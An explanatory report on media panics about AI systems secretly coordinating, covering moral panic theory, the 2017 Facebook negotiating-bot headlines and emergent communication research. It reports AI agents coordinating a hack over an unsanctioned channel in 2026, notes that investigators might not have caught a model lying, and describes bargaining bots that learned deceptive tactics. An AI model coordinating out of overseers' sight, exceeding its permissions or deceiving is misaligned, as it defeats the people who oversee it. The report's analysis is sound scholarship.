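# Media panics over AI systems secretly coordinating, and their effect on public views of AI risk

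## What counts as a media panic, and what "secret coordination" between AI systems can mean

Since about 2016, newspapers and technology sites have reported several times that artificial intelligence (AI) systems had invented a secret language or were secretly conspiring. In 2017, headlines claimed that Facebook had shut down its chatbots in alarm after they made up their own language, when the researchers had only adjusted the experiment and carried on (Kahn, 2026, *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*). An event much closer to those headlines occurred in July 2026, when AI agents (systems that take actions with tools, such as running code) that OpenAI was testing coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents used a message board that nobody had approved, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,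 reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

The phrase "AIs are secretly talking to each other" was therefore badly misleading in one year and roughly accurate in another. Comparing those two cases, and the ones in between, requires a definition of a panic and a way to distinguish the technical events the phrase has described. In this report, an episode is a burst of news and social media coverage claiming that AI systems communicate or plan together in secret, whether or not the claim was true.

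### Moral panic and the problem of proportion

The sociologist Stanley Cohen set out the classic account of a moral panic in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of how Britain reacted to seaside fights between two youth groups, the mods and the rockers. In his account, which Garland (2008) quotes in *On the concept of moral panic*, a condition, event or group of people comes to be seen as a threat to a society's values. The mass media present it in a stylised way, "editors, bishops, politicians and other right-thinking people" line up against it, and accredited experts offer diagnoses and remedies. It then fades, or gets worse and becomes more visible. Some panics are remembered only in folklore, but others lead to changes in the law. Cohen called the people whom the coverage casts as the threat "folk devils".

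In 1994 Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned this narrative into five criteria. Concern means that a reported event makes people anxious, and hostility means that the coverage turns those it blames into folk devils. Consensus means that the reaction is broad and fairly unified, and disproportion means that it is larger than the threat. Volatility means that the alarm erupts suddenly and can subside as quickly. Garland thinks the list leaves out two things that mattered to Cohen: the soul-searching that goes with these outbreaks, and the habit of treating the offence as a symptom of a wider malaise.

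AI episodes fit the criteria unevenly. Concern and volatility are fairly easy to detect by counting articles by date. The target of hostility is harder to identify, because the folk devil could be the chatbot or the company that built it. Goode (2008), in *Moral panics and disproportionality*, finds it difficult to imagine a moral panic without a folk devil. A program can fill that role only for readers who think of it as something like a person. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, see a deeper mismatch. They call the AI case an inverted panic because, in their view, the industry's own leaders cultivate the alarm.

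Consensus is also doubtful. Garland observed in 2008 that unified reactions had become rare, with activists and rival experts contesting alarmist claims in public and journalists writing stories about the panic itself. Kahn's article is one such story, reporting on other outlets' headlines within days. But more dissent need not mean less alarm. *Social media and moral panics* argues that online platforms have on balance made societies more prone to panic.

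Disproportion is the most important part of the definition and has drawn most of the criticism. Goode defends it with the case of the drug LSD in the 1960s. Critics had said that nobody can measure concern against threat, but also that the public's fear of LSD was a reasonable response to the threat. Goode replies that these claims contradict each other, because calling the fear reasonable requires comparing it with the threat. He tests for disproportion by comparing one harm with another. Alcohol injured unborn children and caused delusions without provoking comparable outrage, while in 1966 the chair of a New Jersey drug commission called LSD "the greatest threat facing the country today". Goode also lists clues that a reaction is disproportionate: atrocity stories turn out to be false, coverage presents rare outcomes as typical, reporters do not check the facts, and words like "epidemic"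 and "plague" become more common.

The comparison works for LSD because there were users, injuries and hospital records to count. With AI, much of the disputed harm lies in the future. Garland makes the general point that arguments over proportion are hard to settle when they concern a potential threat as well as actual conduct. Someone who puts the chance of humans losing control of AI at one in ten and someone who puts it at one in a million will disagree about how much newspaper alarm is too much, and counting past incidents will not settle their disagreement. Analysts can also guess wrong. Garland cites Philip Jenkins, who has written several books on moral panics. Jenkins set out to show that the problem of child pornography on the internet was overblown, but became convinced that it was real and neglected.

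For AI episodes, whether a news story described an event correctly is a separate question from whether the public is too worried about AI in general. The first can usually be answered from documents, logs and witnesses, and several of Goode's clues (the false atrocity story, the unchecked claim) bear on it. The second is much more open, and a reader can conclude that the 2017 headlines were wrong without holding any view on it. As Garland says, "moral panic" is a label that outsiders attach to people who would reject it, and it is best read as a critic's judgement on an episode. The label also leaves open whether a related problem is real. Garland gives the example of child abuse, where the British scare over satanic rituals in the early 1990s appears to have had no basis, although ordinary abuse of children was real.

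### Orben's cycle of technology panics

Media sociologists also speak of "media panics" and "technopanics". *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of how people respond to fake news, explains that both terms derive from Cohen's concept. In that tradition, people often fear the medium itself, such as comic books. In AI episodes, the press spreads alarm about a piece of software.

The psychologist Amy Orben explains why such alarms recur in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). She defines a technology panic as a time when the general population worries intensely about a particular technology. She divides the cycle into four stages and names it after Sisyphus, whom the gods of Greek myth condemned to push a boulder uphill forever.

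1. *Panic creation.* A new technology spreads, and people connect it with some change in society that already troubles them. Technological determinism, the belief that technology drives society while people can do little to steer it, makes the connection feel obvious. Orben cites a survey in which 53% of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that nobody can stop.
2. *Political outsourcing.* Politicians gain by standing up to the new thing. In 1954 Senator Estes Kefauver made a name for himself by investigating comic books. The search for an actual solution then passes to scientists, together with funding and prestige.
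3. *Wheel reinvention.* The scientists have no shared theory to build on, so they begin with the broadest question, whether the technology harms its users. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Later researchers put much the same question about television, video games and social media, and only gradually moved on to which users, which content and which circumstances.
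4. *No progress; new panic.* Good evidence arrives too late to guide policy, because by then the technology has become part of daily life and is costly to change. A newer technology takes over the public's attention, and the work starts again from the bottom of the hill.

Orben's cases concern leisure and children, and her third stage describes psychologists studying users, whereas AI episodes are about what the machines might do by themselves. Determinism still fits these episodes very well, since a story about software that escapes its makers is purely determinist. The forgetting also fits, at least in the press. Dhruv Batra, one of the 2017 researchers, told Kahn that in 2026 he felt he was watching the "same movie" again.

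A string of false alarms about an earlier AI system is weak evidence about a later, more capable one. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* points to "privacy panic cycles" over technologies from early portable cameras to drones, in which alarm rose and then faded as people got used to the device, and suggests that at least some present concerns about AI may fade the same way. Some may, but the portable camera changed little while the public got used to it, whereas the agents of 2026 could do things that the chatbots of 2017 could not.

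### Frames and anthropomorphism

A frame is the selection and wording that convey what a story is about, who caused the events and how worried readers should be. Framing begins before anyone writes a headline, when editors decide which events count as news. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), a study of AI coverage in different parts of the world, describes both this selection and how an event is then presented in moral and emotional terms as a risk or a reward.

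In an invented example, engineers train two programs together to share out a warehouse's loading bays. After a week, the programs send each other short strings of numbers whose meaning nobody assigned. Lorries wait less, and the engineers can work out what most of the strings mean from the logs. One newspaper runs the headline "Warehouse programs develop number codes to share loading bays", while another runs "Warehouse AIs invent secret code to shut humans out".

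Both headlines start from the same facts. The second adds a purpose (to shut humans out) that the finding doesn't support, and "secret" suggests concealment, although the engineers have a full record. The first is slanted too, because it leaves out that the engineers cannot read some of the messages, which a safety inspector would want to know. A comparison of coverage with the technical record therefore has to look for understatement as well as exaggeration.

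Anthropomorphism means describing a machine as if it had human wishes, feelings or intentions. It often appears with alarming framing, but either can occur without the other. The headline "Warehouse AIs learn to help each other" is anthropomorphic and cheerful, while "Unreadable machine messages raise safety questions at warehouse" is worrying but not anthropomorphic. An experimenter has to vary the two independently to find out which one affects readers.

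Batra attributes the appeal of such language to people's desire to find meaning and agency, even in things with "perfectly reasonable mechanistic explanations". AI researchers use it as well as journalists. Luccioni and LaCroix note that researchers routinely apply words with strong human associations to narrow technical functions, and warn against inferring from a system's performance that it has the capacities such performance implies in a person. Language models themselves also produce first-person talk of wishes and plans. A reporter can quote that talk accurately, but needs further evidence to treat it as a reliable account of a motive.

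### Four things behind the words

"Secret language" and "coordination" have served as names for at least four different technical events.

**Language drift** is movement away from ordinary human language during training. It arises in reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and those that earn a reward become more likely. If two programs bargain over goods and the reward depends only on the bargain, any wording that leads to a good bargain is reinforced, even if it is ungrammatical. Facebook's 2017 chatbots are an example. In a related process, emergent communication, systems start with meaningless signals and come to use them consistently. Identifying language drift requires knowing whether anyone was still training the system when the odd language appeared and, if so, whether the reward took any account of readable wording.

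**A designed protocol** is a message format that people wrote so that machines could exchange data. Fax machines trade whistles and screeches before they send a page. To a bystander this sounds like a private conversation, but anyone with the published specification can decode it. If engineers wrote the protocol, the machines did not invent it, however strange it sounds in a video clip.

**Role-played text** is talk of secrecy or rebellion that a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to continue text) produces because its prompt or setting makes such talk likely. Kahn applies this explanation to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that set off an episode in early 2026. The models behind those agents were already trained and did not learn from what they posted, so they could not have discovered by trial and error that a private channel would serve them. But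 they had been trained on a lot of science fiction and many forum posts by people asking to continue in private. It helps to ask whether the prompt for such text came from the agent's owner, the theme of the site, or an earlier post that the agent had just read.

**Unsanctioned coordination** means that AI agents exchange messages and divide work when their developers meant to keep them isolated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by one of the investigators (Greenblatt, 2026), reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) used a channel that OpenAI had not approved. An outsider usually cannot tell from the messages alone whether the developers authorised a channel, since two agents that share a task list may be doing what they were built to do. Finding out requires information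 about the system's design and its logs, which the developer controls.

The four can overlap, because drift, design and role-play describe where the words came from, while "unsanctioned" describes whether the agents had permission. Agents might use an ordinary protocol over a forbidden channel, or drift into shorthand on an approved one. The July 2026 case may be a mixture. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes David Rein, a METR staff member who did not work on the investigation, saying that the swarm had developed its "own dialect".

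The origin of a text also doesn't settle whether it is dangerous. Kahn, who is otherwise dismissive of the Moltbook scare, concedes that once agents can act on people's computers, the difference between imitating a plot and carrying one out "may become somewhat moot". The word "secret" can mean that people cannot read a message or that they do not know it exists. The output of the 2017 chatbots looked like gibberish, but the researchers could see it. The agents of July 2026 left at least some lines in plain English, on a board that their developers had never meant them to have.

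### The script in fiction

Audiences knew the story of machines coordinating beyond human understanding long before any laboratory produced anything like it. In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives control of its nuclear missiles to a computer called Colossus, which soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a link to it. The two machines begin with simple arithmetic, move within hours to mathematics that no human knows, and settle on a shared language that neither side's scientists can understand. When the American and Soviet leaders cut the connection, the computers launch missiles. The governments give in, and the combined machine rules the world by the end of the film.

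The 2017 headlines followed the same plot, including the frightened humans who shut the AI down. It is unclear whether the reporters had such films in mind. Science fiction can also reach the news through language models, which train on it and, as Batra pointed out, on the press coverage of his own experiment. A model that continues a conversation among robots is therefore likely to produce lines like those in science fiction, which reporters can then quote as news. Batra called the result "an echo of an echo of an echo".

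### What each kind of evidence can show

Tracing a claim back to its source can establish that a particular report was false. According to Kahn, a researcher who traced the three most viral Moltbook screenshots found that two led to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps and the third showed a post that did not exist. Tracing cannot show how common such fabrications are, because people pick the most striking cases to trace. Technical experiments can isolate a cause. For example, researchers can add a reward for readable English and see whether the agents' language stops drifting. But these experiments cannot establish what agents do outside the laboratory.

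That requires observing live systems, where human prompting and machine behaviour are hard to separate and the records can be enormous. METR's three investigators worked on site at OpenAI for a total of six days and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hack, to search the data. According to Mother Jones, they conceded in their report that they might not have noticed if the model had lied to them.

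Press coverage and public belief require different evidence. Content analysis, the systematic coding of large numbers of articles, measures what the press printed and how it framed the subject, but not what readers believed. *The Many Morals of AI*, for instance, extracts the moral of each news story and compares regions. Coverage and belief can differ widely. After the radio play *The War of the Worlds* aired in 1938, American newspapers ran sensational reports of a terrified nation, but historians have since disputed how many listeners were frightened at all.

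Experiments on readers fill part of that gap. If researchers randomly assign people to read an alarming or a neutral version of the same story, any difference in their later answers beyond chance must come from the wording. The same design can test for a cry-wolf effect, in which people believe a warning less, or respond to it less, because earlier warnings proved false. However, most such experiments measure beliefs minutes after a single article, so they provide little evidence about the effect of years of scattered headlines. Opinion surveys do cover years, and they can show whether worry about AI rose after an episode. It is harder to show from surveys that the episode caused the rise, because people who read about chatbots in a given month also read about layoffs, elections and new products, any of which may have changed their minds.

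## Facebook's negotiating chatbots in 2017: the experiment and the headlines

In mid-June 2017 Facebook's AI laboratory published a paper, a blog post and code about chatbots that haggle over books, hats and balls. About six weeks later, newspapers and broadcasters in several countries ran headlines about a shutdown. The research and much of the coverage are still available, so readers can trace each claim to where it entered the story.

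### The bargaining game

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues set out to build a program that could bargain with a person in ordinary English. According to Facebook's blog post *Deal or no deal*, chatbots at the time could hold short conversations and do simple jobs such as booking a restaurant table. Bargaining is harder because the program has to put an offer into words and respond to someone who wants a different outcome, but it is also easy to score.

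In the game, two players see the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has a private list of what the items are worth, and the whole pool is worth 10 points to each player. The researchers chose the values so that the two players could never both score 10. The players take turns sending messages until one of them signals a deal, and each then separately states who gets what. If the two statements conflict, both players score zero. After ten turns they may also give up, which scores zero.

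To collect examples, the researchers paid American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, 15 cents a game plus a 5-cent bonus for a maximum score. This produced 5,808 conversations, which averaged 6.6 messages of 7.6 words each. The human pairs agreed in about 80% of games, and players averaged 6.0 points.

In one game printed in the paper, the researchers' strongest bot and a person negotiated over four books, two hats and a ball. For the bot, each hat was worth 5 points, and the books and the ball were worth nothing. For the person, each book was worth 1 point, each hat 2 and the ball 2.

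| Division | Bot's points | Person's points |
|---|---|---|
| Bot takes the books and hats, person takes the ball (the bot's opening offer) | 10 | 2 |
| Bot takes the hats, person takes the books and the ball (the final deal) | 10 | 6 |
| Each takes one hat, person takes everything else (nobody proposed this) | 5 | 8 |

The person turned down the opening offer but accepted when the bot asked for the hats alone. The bot had "conceded" four books that were worthless to it and still scored the maximum. Lewis and colleagues describe this as feigning interest in an item in order to give it up later. They report numerous cases, without giving a count, and write that their agents had "learnt to deceive" without anyone designing them to. The tactic doesn't require the program to model what its opponent believes. Greedy openings may simply have led to better deals in the games it practised on.

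### Imitation, then reward

The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate human players by predicting, word by word, what a player would write next, given the items, their values and the conversation so far. It also learned to predict the final division of the items. This is supervised learning, in which a system is corrected against human examples. The resulting bot wrote fluent English but gave in too easily.

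Next came reinforcement learning. A copy of the imitating network played against another copy, and after each game the researchers adjusted the first one according to its score. Every word that the learning agent had written received some credit or blame:

credit for a word = 0.95^(number of words still to come) × (points scored − average points so far)

Suppose the agent scores 8 points when its average so far is 5. If the agent wrote the last word of the conversation, that word gets a credit of 3, and a word ten places earlier gets about 1.8. Positive credit makes the agent more likely to write a word again in a similar position. If the agent had scored 2, the same words would have gotten negative credit and become less likely. The researchers ran 4,086 of these simulated conversations.

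They also added a planning method they called dialogue rollouts. Before sending a message, the program drafted ten candidates, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the candidate with the best average result. The researchers then tested four versions of the bot against the imitation-only bot and against people. The average scores from these tests count games without a deal as zero.

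| Version | Points against the imitation bot (bot / opponent) | Points against people (bot / person) | Games with people that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 / 5.5 | 4.7 / 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 / 4.2 | 4.3 / 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With planning | 7.3 / 5.1 | 5.2 / 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 8.3 / 4.2 | 4.6 / 4.2 | 57.2% |

The large gains against another bot mostly disappeared against people. The version with both additions outscored its human partners, but it tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn, and more than four games in ten ended without a deal. It averaged 4.6 points, slightly less than the imitation bot had earned against people. The blog post's statement that the best agent's performance "matched that of human negotiators" is fair as a comparison with its opponents, but it leaves out the failed games.

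All of these bots wrote in English, and few of the workers who played against them seemed to realize that their opponents weren't people. The strange language came from different training runs, which the paper mentions in a single sentence.

### Why the wording drifted

Lewis and colleagues let only one of the two practising networks learn because, they write, updating both "led to divergence from human language". Facebook's blog post repeats this explanation and adds that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating".

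This could happen because the credit formula includes the score but nothing about grammar. A pool of two books, one hat and three balls can be divided in 24 ways (three choices for the books, two for the hat, four for the balls). To earn points, the agents only have to agree on one of those divisions. They can do so with any string of words that both networks treat the same way, whether or not it is clear English.

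An agent might by chance write "ball ball" where a person would write "two balls". If its partner is a fixed network trained on human conversations, the odd phrase will often confuse it. The deal fails or turns out badly, and the agent becomes less likely to use the phrase again. A partner that is also learning can adapt to the phrase instead. Once the pair starts to make good deals with "ball ball", the formula rewards it as much as correct English, because wording doesn't affect the score, and further small changes can build on it. Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, told the fact-checking site Snopes that the odd usage had appeared after thousands of conversations in early experiments that rewarded only the goal.

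The researchers used two methods to prevent this. They kept the partner fixed, so the learning agent always had to make itself understood to a network that imitated people. After every four updates based on the score, they made one based on the human conversations, which pushed the agent back towards the way people write. The agent's messages still moved slightly away from human wording. On a standard measure of how badly a model predicts real human messages, where lower means closer to human wording, the imitation bot scored 5.47 and the bot with reinforcement learning 5.86. Lewis and colleagues caution that the difference may reflect a change in bargaining strategy, and they found that all their bots could converse with people.

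It is harder to say how much the drifted messages meant. Dhruv Batra, another author, told Co.Design, the design site of the business magazine Fast Company, that if one agent says "the" five times, for example, the other may take it to mean five copies of an item. Kahn reads one line from the experiment, "i i can i i i everything else", as "I'll have three, and you have everything else". That is a reasonable guess, and it fits the line if only the last three "i"s count.

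The full twelve-message exchange between the agents, labelled Bob and Alice, doesn't fit a counting code neatly. The Atlantic published it on 20 June, and Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017) reproduced it. Four of Alice's six messages repeat "to me" eight times, although the game described in the paper never has more than seven items. Alice's messages are also almost identical, while the number of "i"s in Bob's goes up and down. Language Log, a blog written by linguists, compared the text with the repetitive strings that Google Translate produced at the time when given nonsense. Some of the repetition may therefore have been a quirk of this type of network rather than a code.

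However, a Facebook spokesperson told The Atlantic that conversations like this one sometimes ended in successful deals. Two agents choosing at random among 24 divisions would match about once in 24 attempts, so regular success would mean either that the messages carried information or that the agents had settled on a default division. An experimenter could test which was true by changing the number of repetitions and seeing whether the partner's choice changed. Neither the paper nor the blog post reports such a test.

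### From "mostly gibberish" to "dangerous"

The first reports weren't alarming. *Facebook gives bots ability to negotiate, compromise* (2017), published on the day of the announcement, 14 June, covered bots that could bargain and what this might mean for digital assistants. Within two days, Adrienne LaFrance of The Atlantic had written about the bots' language, starting from what she called "a buried line" in Facebook's report. Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017) shared her article on 16 June as having potential for poetry. Three days later, The Next Web's *Facebook's AI accidentally created its own language* (2017) qualified its headline with "well, kinda" and called the language "mostly gibberish". A Language Log post described the system as "a sort of PR stunt built on an experimental accident" and included an offer to bet that nothing descended from it would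 exist in ten years.

The idea that somebody had stopped the language came from Co.Design's article of 14 July, which asked in its headline whether people should stop AI from inventing languages they cannot understand. Two days later, *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand*, a summary on the technology forum Slashdot, quoted the article's introduction to the story, in which researchers realised that their bots were chattering in a new language and "Then they stopped it." The full article explained that Facebook chose to require plain English because it wanted bots that could talk to people, but someone who read only the summary could take "it" to mean the chatter, the bots or the whole project. The Mary Sue's *Artificial Intelligence Invents New Language Humans Can't Understand* retold the article and said that Facebook had luckily "shut the robot revolution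 down before it could begin".

A public dispute between Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, then made the story topical. On 15 July, Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilisation. Zuckerberg called such talk "pretty irresponsible" on 24 July, and Musk replied the next day that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. The experiment had nothing to do with this dispute, but a story about an out-of-control AI at Zuckerberg's own company would have seemed to continue it.

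In late July, coverage began to describe the stopping as a shutdown and to give a motive for it. Digital Journal's *Researchers shut down AI that invented its own language* was an influential version, and its summary survives in two wordings. In a copy on a blog, *Researchers @ Facebook shut down AI that invented its own language* (2017), the researchers shut the system down when they realised it was no longer using English. In EEJournal's *Researchers shut down AI that invented its own language* (2017), dated 28 July, they shut it down because it "prompted concerns we could lose control of AI". It isn't clear which wording is older. The first is a garbled account of a real decision, and the second adds a fear that no researcher is on record as having felt.

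Later versions added to this. PC Gamer's *Facebook kills AI that invented its own language because English was slow*, which cites Digital Journal, said the AI had apparently "grown fed up" with the inconsistencies of English. IFLScience's *Facebook AIs Develop Their Own Language That No Human Can Understand* said Facebook had stopped the program because it worked too well.

In *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI*, an article for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, Sneha (2017) traced how the claim reached India. Most Indian outlets took it from the news agency IANS, which cited a Tech Times report of 30 July. That report linked to an Inquisitr story of 29 July, which had taken the bots' conversation from Co.Design and compared it with Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films. IANS also placed the incident a few days after the quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg,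 although Facebook had published a description of the drift in the bots' language a month before the quarrel. Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* opens with the same false sequence and reports that Facebook acted because "things got out of hand".

The coverage peaked between 31 July and 1 August. Kirkpatrick's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) reposted the opening of the Independent's story on a robotics site. It announced that Facebook "has shut down two artificial intelligences". The Telegraph's headline was "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language". The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017) describes a wave of such stories in the British newspapers that Tuesday, including one in the Mirror with "Robot intelligence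 is dangerous" in its headline. The Sun quoted a robot expert who found the news exciting "but also incredibly scary", according to TruePublica's *Robots Inventing Own Language Is Fake News*, which also objected to the menacing humanoid face that illustrated the Independent's story. In another tabloid's story about the two programs, which had been dividing up hats, a robotics professor warned that similar technology "could be lethal" if it were used in military robots.

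Broadcasters ran similar stories. Canada's Global News published *Facebook pulls plug on AI bots*, and Australia's Seven News spoke of an "artificial intelligence emergency". Some articles contradicted their own headlines. TheBlaze's *Facebook shuts down AI robots after they begin speaking their own language* (2017) reported in its text that the researchers had not been worried about the bots keeping secrets.

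Corrections appeared while the story was still spreading. Batra replied on his Facebook page on the evening of 31 July. In the passages that Netimperative reproduced, he wrote that AI agents inventing languages was "a well-established sub-field of AI", with publications going back decades, and that agents often find unintuitive ways to maximise a reward. He argued that changing the parameters of an experiment was "NOT the same as" shutting down AI, because otherwise every researcher who stops a job on a computer would be shutting down AI. He called some of the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible".

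Gizmodo published a debunking the same day. The BBC and The Register, a British technology site, followed on 1 August. Citi FM in Ghana reprinted the BBC article as *The 'creepy Facebook AI' story that captivated the media* (2017), and The Register's article was *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?*. The Independent's story also changed. The version that Osho News reposted as *FB shuts down AI robots after they start talking to each other* includes a note in brackets that the researchers had not panicked, "as has been suggested elsewhere". IANS reported Batra's complaint on 2 August. But Business Standard published the agency's report under the headline *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017), which still called the episode a malfunction, and the text still referred to Facebook "shutting down one of its AI systems".

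### The headline claims and the record

| Claim | What was true | What was false or missing |
|---|---|---|
| The bots invented a language | When both networks kept learning, they used English words in ways that people do not, and some of these conversations ended in deals. | Nobody showed that the messages had a grammar or a stable vocabulary. |
| The language was secret | People found the messages hard to understand. | The researchers could see every message, and The Atlantic printed an exchange in June. The training gave no reward for hiding anything. |
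| The researchers panicked | Nothing in the record supports this. | Lewis told Snopes that "There was no panic". The June paper mentions the drift only as the reason for a design choice. |
| Facebook shut the bots down | The researchers stopped the runs in which the wording drifted and changed the training. | The project continued, and the change came before the June announcement, so it was not a reaction to events in July. |
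| The bots were dangerous | Unreadable messages are harder to check, and the English-speaking bots had picked up a misleading bargaining tactic. | The programs could only divide imaginary items, and Facebook had not put them into any product. |

The easiest error to demonstrate in the shutdown claim is its timing. The blog post of 14 June describes training the agent on human-like language "to prevent the algorithm from developing its own language". A journalist who read it in late July could have seen that the supposed emergency was over before the public had heard of the bots. In September, Lewis and colleagues presented the work at a language processing conference in Copenhagen.

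"Invented a language" is the most defensible of the five claims, and Facebook itself had used nearly the same words. Whether it is accurate depends on what counts as a language. A writer at Language Log thought the word acceptable in its ordinary sense, since people also speak of "machine language", but he doubted that the system had the word, phrase and sentence structures of a human language. Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student then interning at OpenAI, told The Register that such codes are very simple and "never language-like". Other experiments of the period, in which agents developed signals from scratch, raised the same question.

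### Mistakes in the corrections

The people who debunked the story were right that nobody had panicked, but several made errors of their own, many of them about the shutdown. Lewis told Snopes both that the project had not been shut down and that, when the bots stopped using English as people do, "we stopped those experiments". Gizmodo was therefore close to the truth in saying that Facebook "did indeed shut down the conversation", as was Scripps News in saying that the company "stopped the experiment" and then got the bots to use English. The Logical Indian went further, reporting in *Did Facebook Shut Down A "Creepy AI" For Inventing Its Own Language?* that Facebook did shut down the project, because the AI was "too dumb". Mark Wilson, who wrote the Co.Design article, told BOOM he understood that the bots had been reprogrammed. He said that whether this meant briefly shutting them down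 was a point "where literalism is difficult".

Facebook's published bots negotiated quite well, and even some of the garbled conversations produced deals. The bots whose language drifted failed to negotiate in English, which was the point of the research. The technology correspondent interviewed in WTOP's *No, Facebook did not shut down AI program for getting too smart* (2017) said instead that Facebook had ended the program because the bots failed to negotiate.

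The software that produced the odd messages worked as written. It raised the agents' scores, which took no account of wording. The Register nonetheless attributed the messages to a "software bug" that the researchers found and fixed, and Co.Design had earlier called them a mistake in programming. Calling this a bug implies that the problem was confined to one program, but the same drift in wording can occur in any system that trains two adaptable agents on results alone.

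A more common simplification was that the bots had found a more efficient way to talk. Rash (2017), in *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, claimed that they "received points for efficiency", and in 2026 Kahn was still describing the shorthand as efficient. The paper's scoring gives points only for the items an agent obtains, with no bonus for short messages. The Alice message is 20 words long and conveys very little, whereas the human players' messages averaged fewer than eight words. It is more accurate to say that the training did not penalise strange wording than that it favoured brevity.

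Quartz's *Facebook didn't kill its language-building AI because it was too smart* suggested that the bots were using letters to stand for words, such as "iii" for "want" or "orange". The game had no oranges, and nothing in the paper supports these translations. Snopes called the bots' invented words "easily decipherable", although Lewis said in a statement on the same page that the language was hard for people to understand. Batra had also told Co.Design that "there aren't bilingual speakers of AI and human languages", a remark quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Facebook Pulls the Plug as Two AIs Invent Their Own Language*. Gizmodo repeated a technical error from Co.Design by calling the system a "generative adversarial network", a different method in which one network produces imitations and another tries to detect them.

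Most of these errors make the drift sound either trivial or fully understood. It was harmless in this experiment, but it was a real result. When Snopes asked whether letting AI systems develop their own languages was inherently dangerous, Lewis said no, because such systems "are always trying to achieve the goals that were given to them by people". That answer is less reassuring than it sounds, because the bots in his own paper that pretended to want worthless books were also pursuing the goal they had been given. Quartz pointed out that this pretence might be the more worrying finding. Rash concluded that companies whose AI systems exchange data with other systems need some way to audit those exchanges. Both points were compatible with calling the headlines wrong, but few of the corrections included them.

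The Register also asked who had encouraged the hype. Zachary Lipton, who was about to join Carnegie Mellon University as an assistant professor of machine learning, compared the bots' sentience to that of "a bowl of noodles", but he put some of the blame on corporate laboratories that promote their work aggressively in articles made to look like journalism. Facebook's post is a mild example. It says that the bots can "think intelligently about what to say" and that they developed their own language, but it doesn't show any of that language. The paper described the language more carefully but used the word "deceive". Reporters added the panic and the story of a shutdown, but the picture of scheming, talkative machines came partly from Facebook's own post and paper.

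The story kept circulating after it had been corrected. *If software is narrative*, Simone Natale's article about the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, opens with the worrying tale that news media told in July 2017. In July 2021, the fact-checking site Misbar published *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic* in response to recent social media posts, some of which presented the experiment as new. The posts had drawn hundreds of interactions, and many included photographs of frightening humanoid robots, although the experiment had involved two text programs that failed to keep to English while negotiating how to divide up some balls.

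## Other experiments and demonstrations reported as secret machine languages, 2016 to 2025

Around the time of Facebook's experiment, other researchers trained agents whose signals clearly carried information, and they measured how closely those signals resembled a language. Their results help in judging several other cases that people have described as machines talking in secret, from networks that encrypt messages to phone assistants that switch from English to beeps.

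### How a code arises without intent

The smallest example has a sender, a receiver, two objects and two symbols. The sender sees either a ball or a hat, with equal probability, and sends X or Y. The receiver sees only the symbol and picks an object. If it picks the one the sender saw, both get a point. The symbols have no meaning at the start. Game theorists call this a Lewis signalling game, after the philosopher David Lewis.

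If both players followed fixed rules, there would be 16 combinations, because each player has four possible rules. Two combinations always score, two never do, and the other twelve score half the time. One of the two that always score uses X for ball and Y for hat, and the other uses the reverse.

The players can reach one of these codes by trial and error. Suppose each player chooses by drawing a paper slip from a bag. The sender has a bag for each object, containing one X and one Y. The receiver has a bag for each symbol, containing one "ball" and one "hat". After scoring a point, each player puts back the slip it drew and adds a copy.

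At first they succeed half the time. Suppose that in the first round the sender sees a ball and draws X, and the receiver happens to draw "ball". The sender will now send X for a ball two times in three, and the receiver will answer X with "ball" two times in three. The overall success rate rises only to about 51%, but the odds for the hat have also changed, although no hat has come up yet. A hat sent as X now succeeds one time in three, and a hat sent as Y one time in two. The hat bag will therefore gain Y slips more often than X slips. Over many rounds the pair tends to settle on X for ball and Y for hat. If the first lucky round had paired the ball with Y, they would probably have settled on the opposite code.

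Neither player planned the code or knows that it has one. An observer could not read the code from the Xs and Ys alone, but would work it out within a few rounds if they could also see the objects.

### How far agents' codes resemble language

A code with one symbol for each object is a list of labels. In human languages, speakers also combine words to say things they have never said before. Linguists call this property compositionality.

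In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, Mordatch and Abbeel (2017) trained small groups of simulated agents on a flat surface with coloured landmarks. Each agent had a private goal, such as getting another agent to go to a certain landmark or look at it. The agents shared one reward and could send any of 20 symbols, none of which had a preset meaning. In the main experiments, they couldn't see each other. Their average reward in tests was −0.392 with symbols and −0.920 without them (closer to zero is better). Agents without symbols headed for the middle of all the landmarks.

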